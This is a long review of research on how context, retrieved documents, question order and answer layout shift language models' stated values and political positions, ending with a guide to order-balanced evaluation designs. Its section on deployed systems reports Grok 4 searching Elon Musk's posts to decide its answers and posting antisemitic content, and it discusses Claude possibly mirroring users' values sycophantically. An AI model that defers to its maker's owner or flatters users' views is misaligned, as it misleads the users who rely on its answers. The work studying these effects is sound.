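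| Model | Country comparisons that differed (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, context changed 37% of the country comparisons. Rewording the question changed 10%, and varying the randomness of the model's output changed 5%, the rate expected from chance alone.

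Some changes followed the same pattern in all five models. Relative to its own average, each model favoured Global South countries more in a vlog and Global North countries more under the neutral prompt. Most earlier audits had used only a neutral prompt, so they measured models near one end of their range. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview similarly found that preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

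A writing task contains no new evidence about which country has better vibes, so by the earlier rule for justified shifts it shouldn't change the model's own answer. The model may instead be choosing what suits the task, as someone hired to write a vlog script reasonably would. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. The persona account, in which text makes some characters more likely than others, would also predict these results.

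Even the answers to factual questions changed in 31% of comparisons. These changes can't reflect values, because a fact such as Switzerland's life expectancy is the same in a Reddit post as in a school essay. Some of the shifts on matters of taste may have the same causes, such as more casual reasoning or settling on an answer sooner. In news articles, models typically settled on an answer around the middle of their reasoning, compared with the last third under the neutral prompt.

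### What a 2.47-fold change means

The last column of the table averages 2.47. To get each model's figure, Trhlik and colleagues took every pair of outcomes and divided one's utility by the other's in each of the five contexts, with "no change" set to zero. They then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest and took the median over all pairs.

Chance alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. If the five scattered by about 40% around the same true value, the largest would typically be 2.47 times the smallest. Chance probably explains less than this, because each utility estimate drew on 980 choices per context, but running one context again would show how much. The average change between pairs of contexts is smaller, at 1.55-fold.

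The ratio of 2.47 also differs from the exchange rate in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues estimated numbers of lives, using curves on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number. If utility equals ln N, for instance, it is 2 at about 7 lives and 4 at about 55. Doubling the utility can therefore mean an eightfold change in lives, so 2.47 can't be taken as the factor by which GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives would vary.

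A change in rank is easier to interpret. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the neutral prompt would not have detected this change.

### What each side can accept

The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so Trhlik and colleagues can accept that models keep roughly the same order of priorities across contexts. Their control tests also support Mazeika and colleagues' finding that rewording a question has little effect.

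A correlation of 0.96 still leaves room for a good deal of movement. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, 0.96 corresponds to a typical movement of about four places. The correlation stays high because nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease are never likely to trade places. Mazeika and colleagues can therefore accept that close choices and exchange rates depend on the task, without giving up the broad ranking.

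The sides' findings about larger models are also compatible, although they seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models make more coherent choices, while in the writing tasks the smallest model changed least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most often. *Navigating the Political Compass* (2025) tested 15 multilingual models in different languages and likewise found that the smaller ones expressed a steadier ideology. A capable model could be very consistent within each context because it adapts fully to each one. If so, coherence under one prompt is poor evidence that a retrieved document won't change a model's values.

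### A paragraph about a table

The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 statements and scores their answers from −10 to +10 on two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement. The articles described everyday objects, kinds of music or American presidents.

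The models answered in their own words, and a second model converted each answer into a degree of agreement. D'Avenia and Basile asked each question 40 ways, combining ten wordings with four techniques for making a model take a side. The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered so that it rarely refuses. The table shows how far its scores moved on average from those with no added paragraph. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or toward authoritarianism.

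| Subject of the paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19 | +0.33 |
| Bottle | +1.07 | +0.35 |
| Cup | +1.02 | +0.40 |
| Plate | +0.91 | +0.42 |
| Sink | +0.68 | +0.97 |
| Chair | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |

Four of the six objects had a statistically significant effect on the economic score, and the sink had one on the social score. A one-point shift is about equal to the gap the test's website gave between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on the economic scale in 2016.

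The paragraphs about presidents mostly produced assimilation, apparently through imitation. The model sometimes wrote in Trump's voice, addressing the reader as "Folks", and occasionally it spoke as a sink. For the presidents, it had read a short biography with no argument about taxes, so imitation explains the shift better than an update on evidence does.

Imitation can't explain why paragraphs about objects would push answers to the right, since a paragraph about a table expresses no political view. The irrelevant text may instead distract the model and make its answers less consistent, which would move its score toward the centre. Language models tend to start on the liberal side, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, so for most of them this would be a move to the right. If this explanation is correct, the same paragraph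 should push a model that starts on the right toward the left, which would be easy to test.

The finding may be specific to the model. Objects had little effect on either version of Mistral 7B that D'Avenia and Basile tried. The unaltered Llama model took no clear position in about 35% of its answers, which makes its scores unreliable. When it did take a position, the altered version matched its exact degree of agreement only 68% of the time. Results for the altered model therefore don't carry over directly to the one people use.

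A paragraph about a cup shifted one model's answers, while long software logs did not shift GPT-4o's. The models differ greatly in size, but the difference in results could also come from the measures. Mazeika and colleagues looked for changes in how a model ranked widely different outcomes, and small shifts hardly affect such a ranking. The Political Compass adds up many answers on one subject, so a slight lean in the same direction on each answer produces a visible change in the total.

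Kamal and colleagues found further signs that the test partly measures how a model answers questions in general, as well as its politics. They trained four small models on eight datasets, half political and half neutral, and both kinds of data changed the scores about equally often. For Llama 3, neutral data significantly changed the social score in all four types of task, and political data did so in three.

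The experiments on abortion and assisted dying show that people often change their answers when the framing changes. Kamal and colleagues say that people do not, and contrast them with models on this basis. The contrast is more convincing for neutral text, since nobody expects a page about crockery to change a voter's view of taxation.

### Questions in random order

When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one reply, each answer becomes context for the next. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE each play about 8,000 invented Koreans. The models answered questions about digital services and attitudes to technology, and Kim and Cho compared the answers with a national survey.

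One of the largest gaps was for short videos, which 62.3% of people in the national survey had used, compared with 24.8% of Gemini's simulated Koreans. Kim and Cho had always asked the questions in the same order, so an earlier question could have caused the error, but the underestimate remained when they randomized the order. They also tested a version of the question that named the places where people watch short videos, and found that the underestimate did depend on wording.

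This rules out one fixed order as the main cause of that error, but it is weak evidence about order effects in general. Random order spreads the influence of earlier questions over the whole panel, so individual answers could still have changed in ways that cancelled out. The question also measured the model's guess about who watches short videos, which is a belief about behaviour rather than a value.

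### When two answers disagree

A sharper test looks at pairs of answers instead of averages. The QQ equality, the pattern that Wang and colleagues found in human surveys, concerns the chance that someone answers "yes" to one of two questions and "no" to the other. According to the equality, this chance is the same whichever question comes first:

q = P(answers disagree | A first) − P(answers disagree | B first) = 0

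The share of people who say "yes" to each question can still change with the order. It did in the Clinton and Gore poll, although the share who answered the two questions differently was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%).

The name is short for "quantum question", because the equality follows from a model of judgement that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, shows that a much simpler process has the same result. Suppose that a share r of people repeat their first answer, and everyone else answers the second question independently. If a and b are the shares who say "yes" to each question when it comes first, then

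shift in B when asked second = r(a − b)

chance of disagreement = (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The shift is ordinary assimilation, since B moves toward A. Swapping a and b doesn't change the chance of disagreement, so the equality holds exactly. A model that satisfies the equality might therefore only be repeating itself.

To test a language model, Kang needed the probability of every combination of answers. He asked the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two possible answers. He then split the conversation into two branches, wrote one answer into each as if the model had given it, and asked the second question in both. For example, suppose that a model says "yes" to the first question with probability 0.6. It then says "no" to the second with probability 0.3 in the "yes" branch, and "yes" with probability 0.2 in the "no" branch. The chance of disagreement is

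0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26

Repeating the procedure with the questions reversed gives the other half of q. The branches cover both first answers, so the method needs no repeated sampling and includes answers the model would rarely give.

### Answers that are nearly certain

Kang applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from earlier surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed, and five were new. He counted a pair as satisfying the equality if q lay between −0.02 and +0.02, and five of the 18 pairs did.

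Kang puts little weight on that result because the answers to 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, which he defines as the model giving one answer a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements for that pair. When he asked the model to play a survey respondent from a particular year, seven of eight pairs were still saturated.

In a human survey, a 60% "yes" means that people differ. A saturated model is like a single respondent who is sure of the answers. If every answer is certain, the two answers either always agree or always disagree in each order, so q can only be −1, 0 or +1. For one pair, q moved from −0.01 to −1.00 when the model played a respondent. The equality was designed to detect fine regularities in a divided population, so it can detect little in answers that barely vary.

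The certainty depended on the answers' labels rather than their content. When Kang swapped which answer "A" stood for in 13 pairs, the result of the equality test changed for four of them. On one pair from a 1997 survey, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 represents neither result.

High confidence can therefore reflect either a strong preference or a bias toward one answer letter. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing confidence as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences. They first average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks "A" counts as undecided. Reading probabilities from one fixed layout could make that bias look like a strong preference.

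Kang tested one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. But when a model's answer is saturated, a small shift in percentage points is weak evidence that a retrieved document had little influence. Suppose a passage lowers a model's support for a policy from 99.9% to 99%. A researcher would report a shift of less than one percentage point, but the odds of support have fallen by a factor of ten. The same change in odds would move an undecided model from 50% to 9%.

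### The position and wording of the answers

The order of the answer choices matters in longer questionnaires too. Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews, changing the questions or answers in ten ways. Kang reports that almost all the models showed a recency bias, favouring the last answer. A model with this bias looks more agreeable on a scale that ends with "strongly agree" than on one that ends with "strongly disagree".

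The effect also appears in forced choices between two options. In the country experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, about a fifth of the choices changed when the two countries swapped places. They left these choices out of their main test, which makes their 37% more convincing, since a preference for one position can't have produced it. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues, which Trhlik and colleagues set out to re-examine, found 97% consistency, so the problem evidently varies between models and prompts.

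Some models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. EXAONE's errors in the Korean panel were consistent with this tendency, while Gemini's followed a stereotype about age. Kim and Cho would have reached different conclusions about Koreans depending on which model they used, even though the invented people came from the same source.

Wording also affects the political tests. Kamal and colleagues ran the Political Compass with ten versions of the instructions and a range of settings for how models choose their words. The settings hardly mattered, but the instructions strongly affected economic scores. On 8 Values, a similar test, the instructions affected every score of every model. The language of the question can matter too, according to *Navigating the Political Compass*, although GPT-4o's utilities were stable in seven languages. Ranking widely spaced outcomes is again less sensitive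 to how the question is asked.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely than when they had to choose from a list. They also noted that real users seldom ask survey questions. Kang cites a related finding by Wang and colleagues that the answer indicated by a model's first-token probabilities can differ from the one it goes on to write.

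### How a format effect can look like a change of values

If a question's format shifts a model's answers by a constant amount, the shift mostly cancels out of a before-and-after comparison, but a document may change the size of that shift. GPT-4o defaulted to "A" when its preference was weak, so a document that makes a model less sure could increase the effect of the option's letter on its answer.

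A simple formula shows how this might mislead a researcher. Suppose that option A supports a policy and that the probability of choosing it is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + b))

where v is the model's preference for the policy and b is its pull toward the letter "A". A model with v = −1 leans against the policy, and without any pull toward the letter it supports the policy 27% of the time. Now suppose that a long tool output raises b from 0 to 1 and leaves v alone. Support rises to 50%, and the researcher reports a shift of 23 points. If the supporting statement had been option B, support would have fallen to 12%. The average of the two layouts is 31%, which is close to where the model started.

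Refusals can also distort the comparison if a document changes which questions the model declines. D'Avenia and Basile avoided this problem by using an altered model, but few people use that model.

Questionnaires are most trustworthy for preferences between very different outcomes, such as saving a life over receiving money. They can also show that a model answers the same question differently in two contexts. They are much weaker evidence for a model's exact position on a political scale, or for the number of lives it would trade, because both depend on the layout and the task.

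Supporting and opposing ProCon passages moved the answers in opposite directions, so a format effect is a less likely explanation for those results. The paragraphs about cups and plates have no opposing version. They did change one model's economic score, but this could as easily be a change in how the model handles the test as a change in the politics it expresses.

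## Observations of deployed systems

In a product, the developer's instructions, the search system and the user's wording all affect an answer, and outsiders usually see only the answer. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception in July 2025 because it showed users its search queries and some of its reasoning.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Although the question hadn't mentioned Elon Musk, Grok searched his social network, X, for posts from his account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and then answered "Israel". According to the Ars Technica article *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, its visible reasoning included the sentence "Elon Musk's stance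 could provide context, given his influence". The Decoder (2025) reported the same behavior with questions about abortion and US immigration, and noted that xAI had not officially instructed Grok to follow Musk's views.

When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web because it has none and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement that Willison reproduced on 15 July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that earlier that month xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok had then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Grok had apparently retrieved its own earlier output and treated it as evidence of its identity.

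xAI also explained the searches for Musk's posts. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had made it. It therefore looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. Willison had already suggested that the behaviour was probably unintended.

The visible record supports only part of this explanation. It contains the query, the answer and a sentence about Musk's influence, but nothing about aligning with the company. xAI may have inferred the motive from fuller logs, though a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determined its answer. The record also doesn't show that Musk's posts changed the answer. Testing that would require asking Grok the question many times with the search blocked, and it might still answer "Israel".

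The case is therefore better evidence of what Grok searched for than of how it responded to the results. xAI's fix also targeted the searches. The company changed the system prompt and published the new version. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) states that outside sources "cannot be trusted" about Grok's identity or preferences, and instructs it to avoid searching in such cases even when a user asks it to. For controversial questions that do need a search, Grok should look for sources representing all sides. The prompt also instructs Grok to trust its own values, which is a little odd because xAI had said the trouble began when Grok reasoned that it had no opinions. xAI's statement gave no figures for how often the searches had occurred or how well the fix worked.

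### Values in real Claude conversations

Anthropic studied ordinary use on a much larger scale in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 700,000 Claude conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies, such as career advice, depended substantially on interpretation. Of the original conversations, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

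For privacy reasons, Claude models extracted the data from the conversations. They listed the values that Claude's replies stated or implied, but only the values that users stated outright. They also recorded the task and whether Claude supported or resisted the user's values. Human reviewers found that the extracted values matched the conversation 98.8% of the time.

The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which describe good service more than a moral or political position. Rarer values depended more on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, for instance, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Huang and colleagues measured these associations with

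r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

where O is how often a value and a task occurred together, E is how often they would do so by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares of the value and the task. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for controversial historical events, far above the significance threshold of 4.33. This rules out chance but doesn't show how strong the association is. Ten times as many conversations with the same percentages would give a score about three times as high.

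The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. Over a third of conversations contained no user values to respond to, and among the rest the shares were about 66% and 8%. When the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1% of the time if it was supportive and 1.2% of the time if it strongly resisted.

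When Claude expresses the same value as a user, it may be adopting the user's value, or it may be responding to the task, since users with different values also ask for different things. Users who expressed the value "authenticity" were most often working on marketing copy, fiction or job applications. Claude may have stressed authenticity because good marketing copy needs it, whoever is asking. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to send the same request with different user values attached, and real conversations don't include such matched requests.

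The method also counts Claude as expressing a value when Claude helps the user achieve it, so some mirroring is automatic. It does not record who raised a value first. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a controlled experiment, suggests that context causes some of the shift in the values AI systems express. It varied what ten models were told about the user, as well as the wording and premises of questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When the user stated a political ideology, the answers moved toward it.

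Neither study concerns retrieved documents. Claude gained web search on 20 March 2025, as Willison noted at the time, about a month after Huang and colleagues' sample ended. Anthropic offered it first to paying users in the United States, according to its announcement, *Claude can now search the web*. A sample from today's Claude would include many conversations in which search results could also have affected the values expressed.

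### What the providers' bias tests cover

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) excludes behavior tied to web search from its evaluation, on the grounds that search involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. That separation makes sense for engineers trying to correct the model, but users receive answers shaped by both the model and the search systems.

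The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as offering personal political opinions or covering only one side. The older o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged questions produced more, especially those with liberal wording. The user's wording can therefore shift an answer. A retrieved page with equally charged wording might do the same, but this test can't measure that.

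OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those unrelated to politics. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political replies were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. It doesn't say whether the sample included replies based on web searches.

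*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair were written from opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model graded whether the replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and above GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The comparison with GPT-5 is uneven because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt.

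Anthropic says its test of even-handedness "only evaluates one response to one short prompt at a time". The post gives each model's reasoning and system prompt settings but doesn't mention web search, so the scores aren't evidence of how even-handed the same models are after reading search results.

Some later audits also test models without added material. In *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), the University of Copenhagen describes a study from February and March 2026 that asked models to take positions on statements from Danish election questionnaires without giving them background information. The answers provide a baseline but don't show what a search would change.

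### Voting advice with and without search

Only one published audit seems to have compared the same assistants' political recommendations with search on and off. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests for voting advice to five search-enabled assistants during the last week of campaigning for Japan's February 2026 election. Each request described an invented voter's gender and region, and most added the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues. The assistant had to recommend one of 11 parties.

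Left-leaning opinions sharply increased recommendations for the Japanese Communist Party. For example, opposing constitutional amendment raised the party's share by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the system, although two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, also oppose amendment. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what is accessible on the web, since the Communist Party's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. They also found that models often labelled party pages as news, though they concede that the Communist Party's newspaper does look like a news source.

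Blocking AI crawlers could well distort what AI systems find. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. But the sources cited in the Japanese study don't fit the explanation well. Grok 4.1 Fast, searching the web without X, relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, yet opposition to the amendment raised its Communist recommendations by 97 points. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42% of its answers, and its Communist recommendations rose by 66 points.

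After the election, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test with search on and off. The table shows, in percentage points, how much left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations in the newest models.

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

When four older models were retested without search, the effect was much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. Live search therefore can't be the main explanation for most of these models. The party's open website may still have contributed through the models' training data.

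Option order is another possible explanation. The prompt listed the Communists fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth. A model that chose the first listed party that matched the voter's opinion would often choose the Communists, with or without search. Shuffling the list would test this.

Two answers may account for most of the large apparent effect of search on Grok 4.20's recommendations for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Compared with voters who gave no opinion, right-leaning voters were 33 points less likely to be recommended the LDP with search on and 29 points more likely with search off. But only four of the 100 voters in each condition gave no opinion, and the published figures are consistent with Grok recommending the LDP to three of those four with search and one without. In that case, Grok recommended the LDP to 42% of right-leaning voters with search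 and 54% without.

Search most clearly affected whether Gemini 3.1 Pro answered. It declined to recommend a party in 96 of 100 cases without search, but with search it usually recommended one if the voter had given an opinion. A stance score that leaves out refusals would not show this change.

The source of the search results mattered less. Letting Grok 4.1 Fast search X as well as the web changed no party's overall share by more than two points, but among voters who gave no opinion, the LDP's share fell from 49.8% to 40.7%. Search results may matter more when the user gives the model less information, though this comparison uses only about 300 answers from each version. The small overall effect fits the laboratory finding by Geng and colleagues that web research shifted stated views less than long reading did.

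Other audits don't isolate the effect of search in this way. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) includes Copilot, which searched the live web, and ChatGPT-4o, which did not, but these are different assistants. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news, but they measured accuracy, not political stance.

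The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. As The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The study's most striking figure is that 90% of answers about elections failed, but this combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources. A lean in the finished answers also doesn't reveal whether it came from the model or from what it read. (Hall, who co-wrote the Japanese study, discloses in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) that Forum AI pays him as an adviser.)

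### The political leaning of cited sources

Researchers have more often measured the sources that assistants cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from more than 24,000 conversations that people had with 12 search models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The table shows the percentage of those news citations in each category.

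| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5 | 0.3 | 96.2 |
| Google | 26.3 | 0.8 | 92.2 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 | 1.2 | 89.7 |

Most of the other citations went to outlets in the political centre. Left-leaning outlets clearly outnumbered right-leaning ones, but the ratings describe an outlet's audience, not the article cited. They run from −1 to +1 according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans in the United States shared the outlet's links on Twitter. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning by this measure, which is little evidence of their politics at home. Most of the questions weren't political, and Yang did not measure the stance of the answers.

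The choice of questions can also create an apparent lean. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that search-enabled GPT models tended to cite highly credible, left-leaning sources. But it tested them on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined, and 44% to 59% of the answers linked to PolitiFact's own article. PolitiFact scores −0.3 on the same scale, so Yang's cut-off of −0.33 would place it in the centre.

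*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a public information service in Iceland before a referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Only 153 of the web citations were to news outlets covered by a national survey, and 57% of those went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

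Reviewers judged that 91.5% of web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of archive answers. The gap arose mostly because the archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and the model indicated when it lacked information. However, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of web answers. Einarsson and colleagues didn't score the answers' stance on Europe, so the comparison can't show whether the different sources changed it.

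Citations are also an incomplete record of what a model reads. In the Japanese study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had web search available but included a link in only 0.1% of its answers. Even when answers include links, researchers often can't rate the linked sites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) could match only 18.7% of the sites cited in Google's AI summaries to a database of political leanings.

Instructions about which sources to use may have only a modest effect. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted sites to the prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose from 12% to 21%. xAI's instruction to search for sources representing all sides is a similar remedy, so it would need its own test before anyone could assume it had made Grok's sources balanced.

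## How to build a value evaluation that randomises order

A researcher who can run a model directly has more control than an outside auditor of a deployed product. Suppose the researcher wants to know how five retrieved documents affect a model's support for banning cars from a city centre. The experiment has to vary the documents' stance on the ban and make sure that any change in the model's support isn't due to the documents' order, the layout of the answers or chance.

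### A fixed set of documents and five arms

The researcher first saves the documents' text and original ranking, the prompt template, and the model's version and settings. Otherwise, if a web page changes between two runs, the researcher could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the documents' stance. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), which compares models' answers to therapy cases, gives the random seed used to generate its presentation orders and a cryptographic hash of both the prompt template and the file of cases. Anyone can compare hashes to check that a later run used exactly the same text.

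A company can change a hosted model without notice, even if the evaluation uses a snapshot. Mixing runs from the experiment's different conditions over time helps, because any change then affects all the conditions equally.

| Arm | Documents in the input | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | No documents | Gives the starting level of support, p₀ |
| Irrelevant | Five on another subject, equally long | Measures the effect of extra text as such |
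| Balanced | Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | Measures the effect of relevant text with no overall lean |
| Supporting | Five in favour of the ban | Gives p_pro |
| Opposing | Five against the ban | Gives p_con |

The balanced arm has the same mix as the quota Yang and colleagues used as a remedy. It can't replace the arm without documents, even if support is 50% in both. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models that had already read one document on each side needed more new evidence to change their answers than models that had read nothing. If irrelevant documents often make the model refuse, as they did in Yeh and Li's experiment on factual questions, neutral passages about city traffic are a better control.

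The supporting and opposing documents should match in length, type of source and strength of argument. Length is easy to check, but strength needs human judges, who can rate how persuasive each document is without knowing how the model responded to it. The question's wording must not favour either side. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how evidence changes models' opinions, points out that earlier work on the influence of evidence ignored this problem. A simple precaution is to ask in half the trials whether the city should ban cars and in the other half whether it should keep allowing them, and to score all the answers by how much they support the ban.

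### Ten orders instead of 120

Five documents can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Running all of them is practical for a few questions but takes a lot of compute for hundreds. As a compromise, *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on factual questions, tested every order of small document sets but only six preset arrangements of larger ones. The presets target known weaknesses, such as models overlooking the middle of the input, but an average over six hand-picked arrangements doesn't estimate the average over all orders.

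A Latin square needs only five orders and puts each document in each position once. The simplest version moves the first document to the end each time: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD. But B comes directly after A in four of the five orders and never directly before it. If A is a report of falling shop takings that makes the next document look naive, B is affected far more often than the others.

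A Williams design is a Latin square that also balances these neighbours. One square is enough for an even number of documents, but an odd number needs two. Clinical researchers use the same designs when patients take several drugs in turn, and the protocol for *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)* uses a pair of squares for this reason. For five documents, the pair gives ten sequences:

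| First square | Second square |
|---|---|
| A B E C D | D C E B A |
| B C A D E | E D A C B |
| C D B E A | A E B D C |
| D E C A B | B A C E D |
| E A D B C | C B D A E |

Each document appears twice in each position and comes directly before every other document twice. Each sequence in the second square reverses one in the first, so each document also comes somewhere before every other document in exactly half of the sequences.

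Random shuffling is simpler and also correct on average, but ten random orders can easily be unbalanced. A particular document has about a one in nine chance of never coming first. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) combines the two methods by keeping the Williams square but randomly assigning its letters to the items. If the car-ban researcher repeats this random assignment for every question, all 120 orders are equally likely, and each question still gets a balanced set of ten.

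A Williams design balances only positions and immediate neighbours. *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that answers to factual questions varied substantially with the order of five documents even when the document containing the answer always came first, so the order of the other four can matter. Running all 120 orders on a few questions would show how much variation the design's ten sequences miss.

### The order of the answers and their labels

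Averaging over both orders of the answers cancels a model's preference for the letter "A" or for whichever answer comes first, but it doesn't reveal which of the two preferences the model has. To find out, the researcher needs four layouts: support listed first and labelled A, support first and labelled B, and the same two with opposition first.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites an experiment in which the letters caused most of the bias and the positions much less. A developer could remove the letters if a model favours one of them, but that would not help if the model favours a position.

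*GYROval* also shows the risk of not randomising order. Didenko and colleagues kept the answers in a fixed order after a pilot found no substantial effect, but they no longer have the pilot's details. Using a word-based rule, they could identify which answer raised the score in 141 of the 225 items, and that answer came second in 129 of them. A model that simply preferred the second answer would therefore look more secular and more committed to personal freedom than it otherwise would.

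Testing every combination of ten document orders and four layouts would require 40 runs per question in each arm. The researcher can reduce this to ten by rotating the layouts so that each occurs five times across two questions. Every arm has to use the same rotation, or the layouts could create a difference between arms.

### Fresh sessions and sequences

Carry-over is the change in an answer when the question comes in a sequence, after others in the same conversation, instead of in a fresh session:

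carry-over = p(support | question in a sequence) − p(support | question in a fresh session)

To find out what carries over from earlier in the sequence, the researcher can run it once with the earlier documents left in and once with only the earlier questions and answers. The documents supplied with the car ban question should be the same in both runs.

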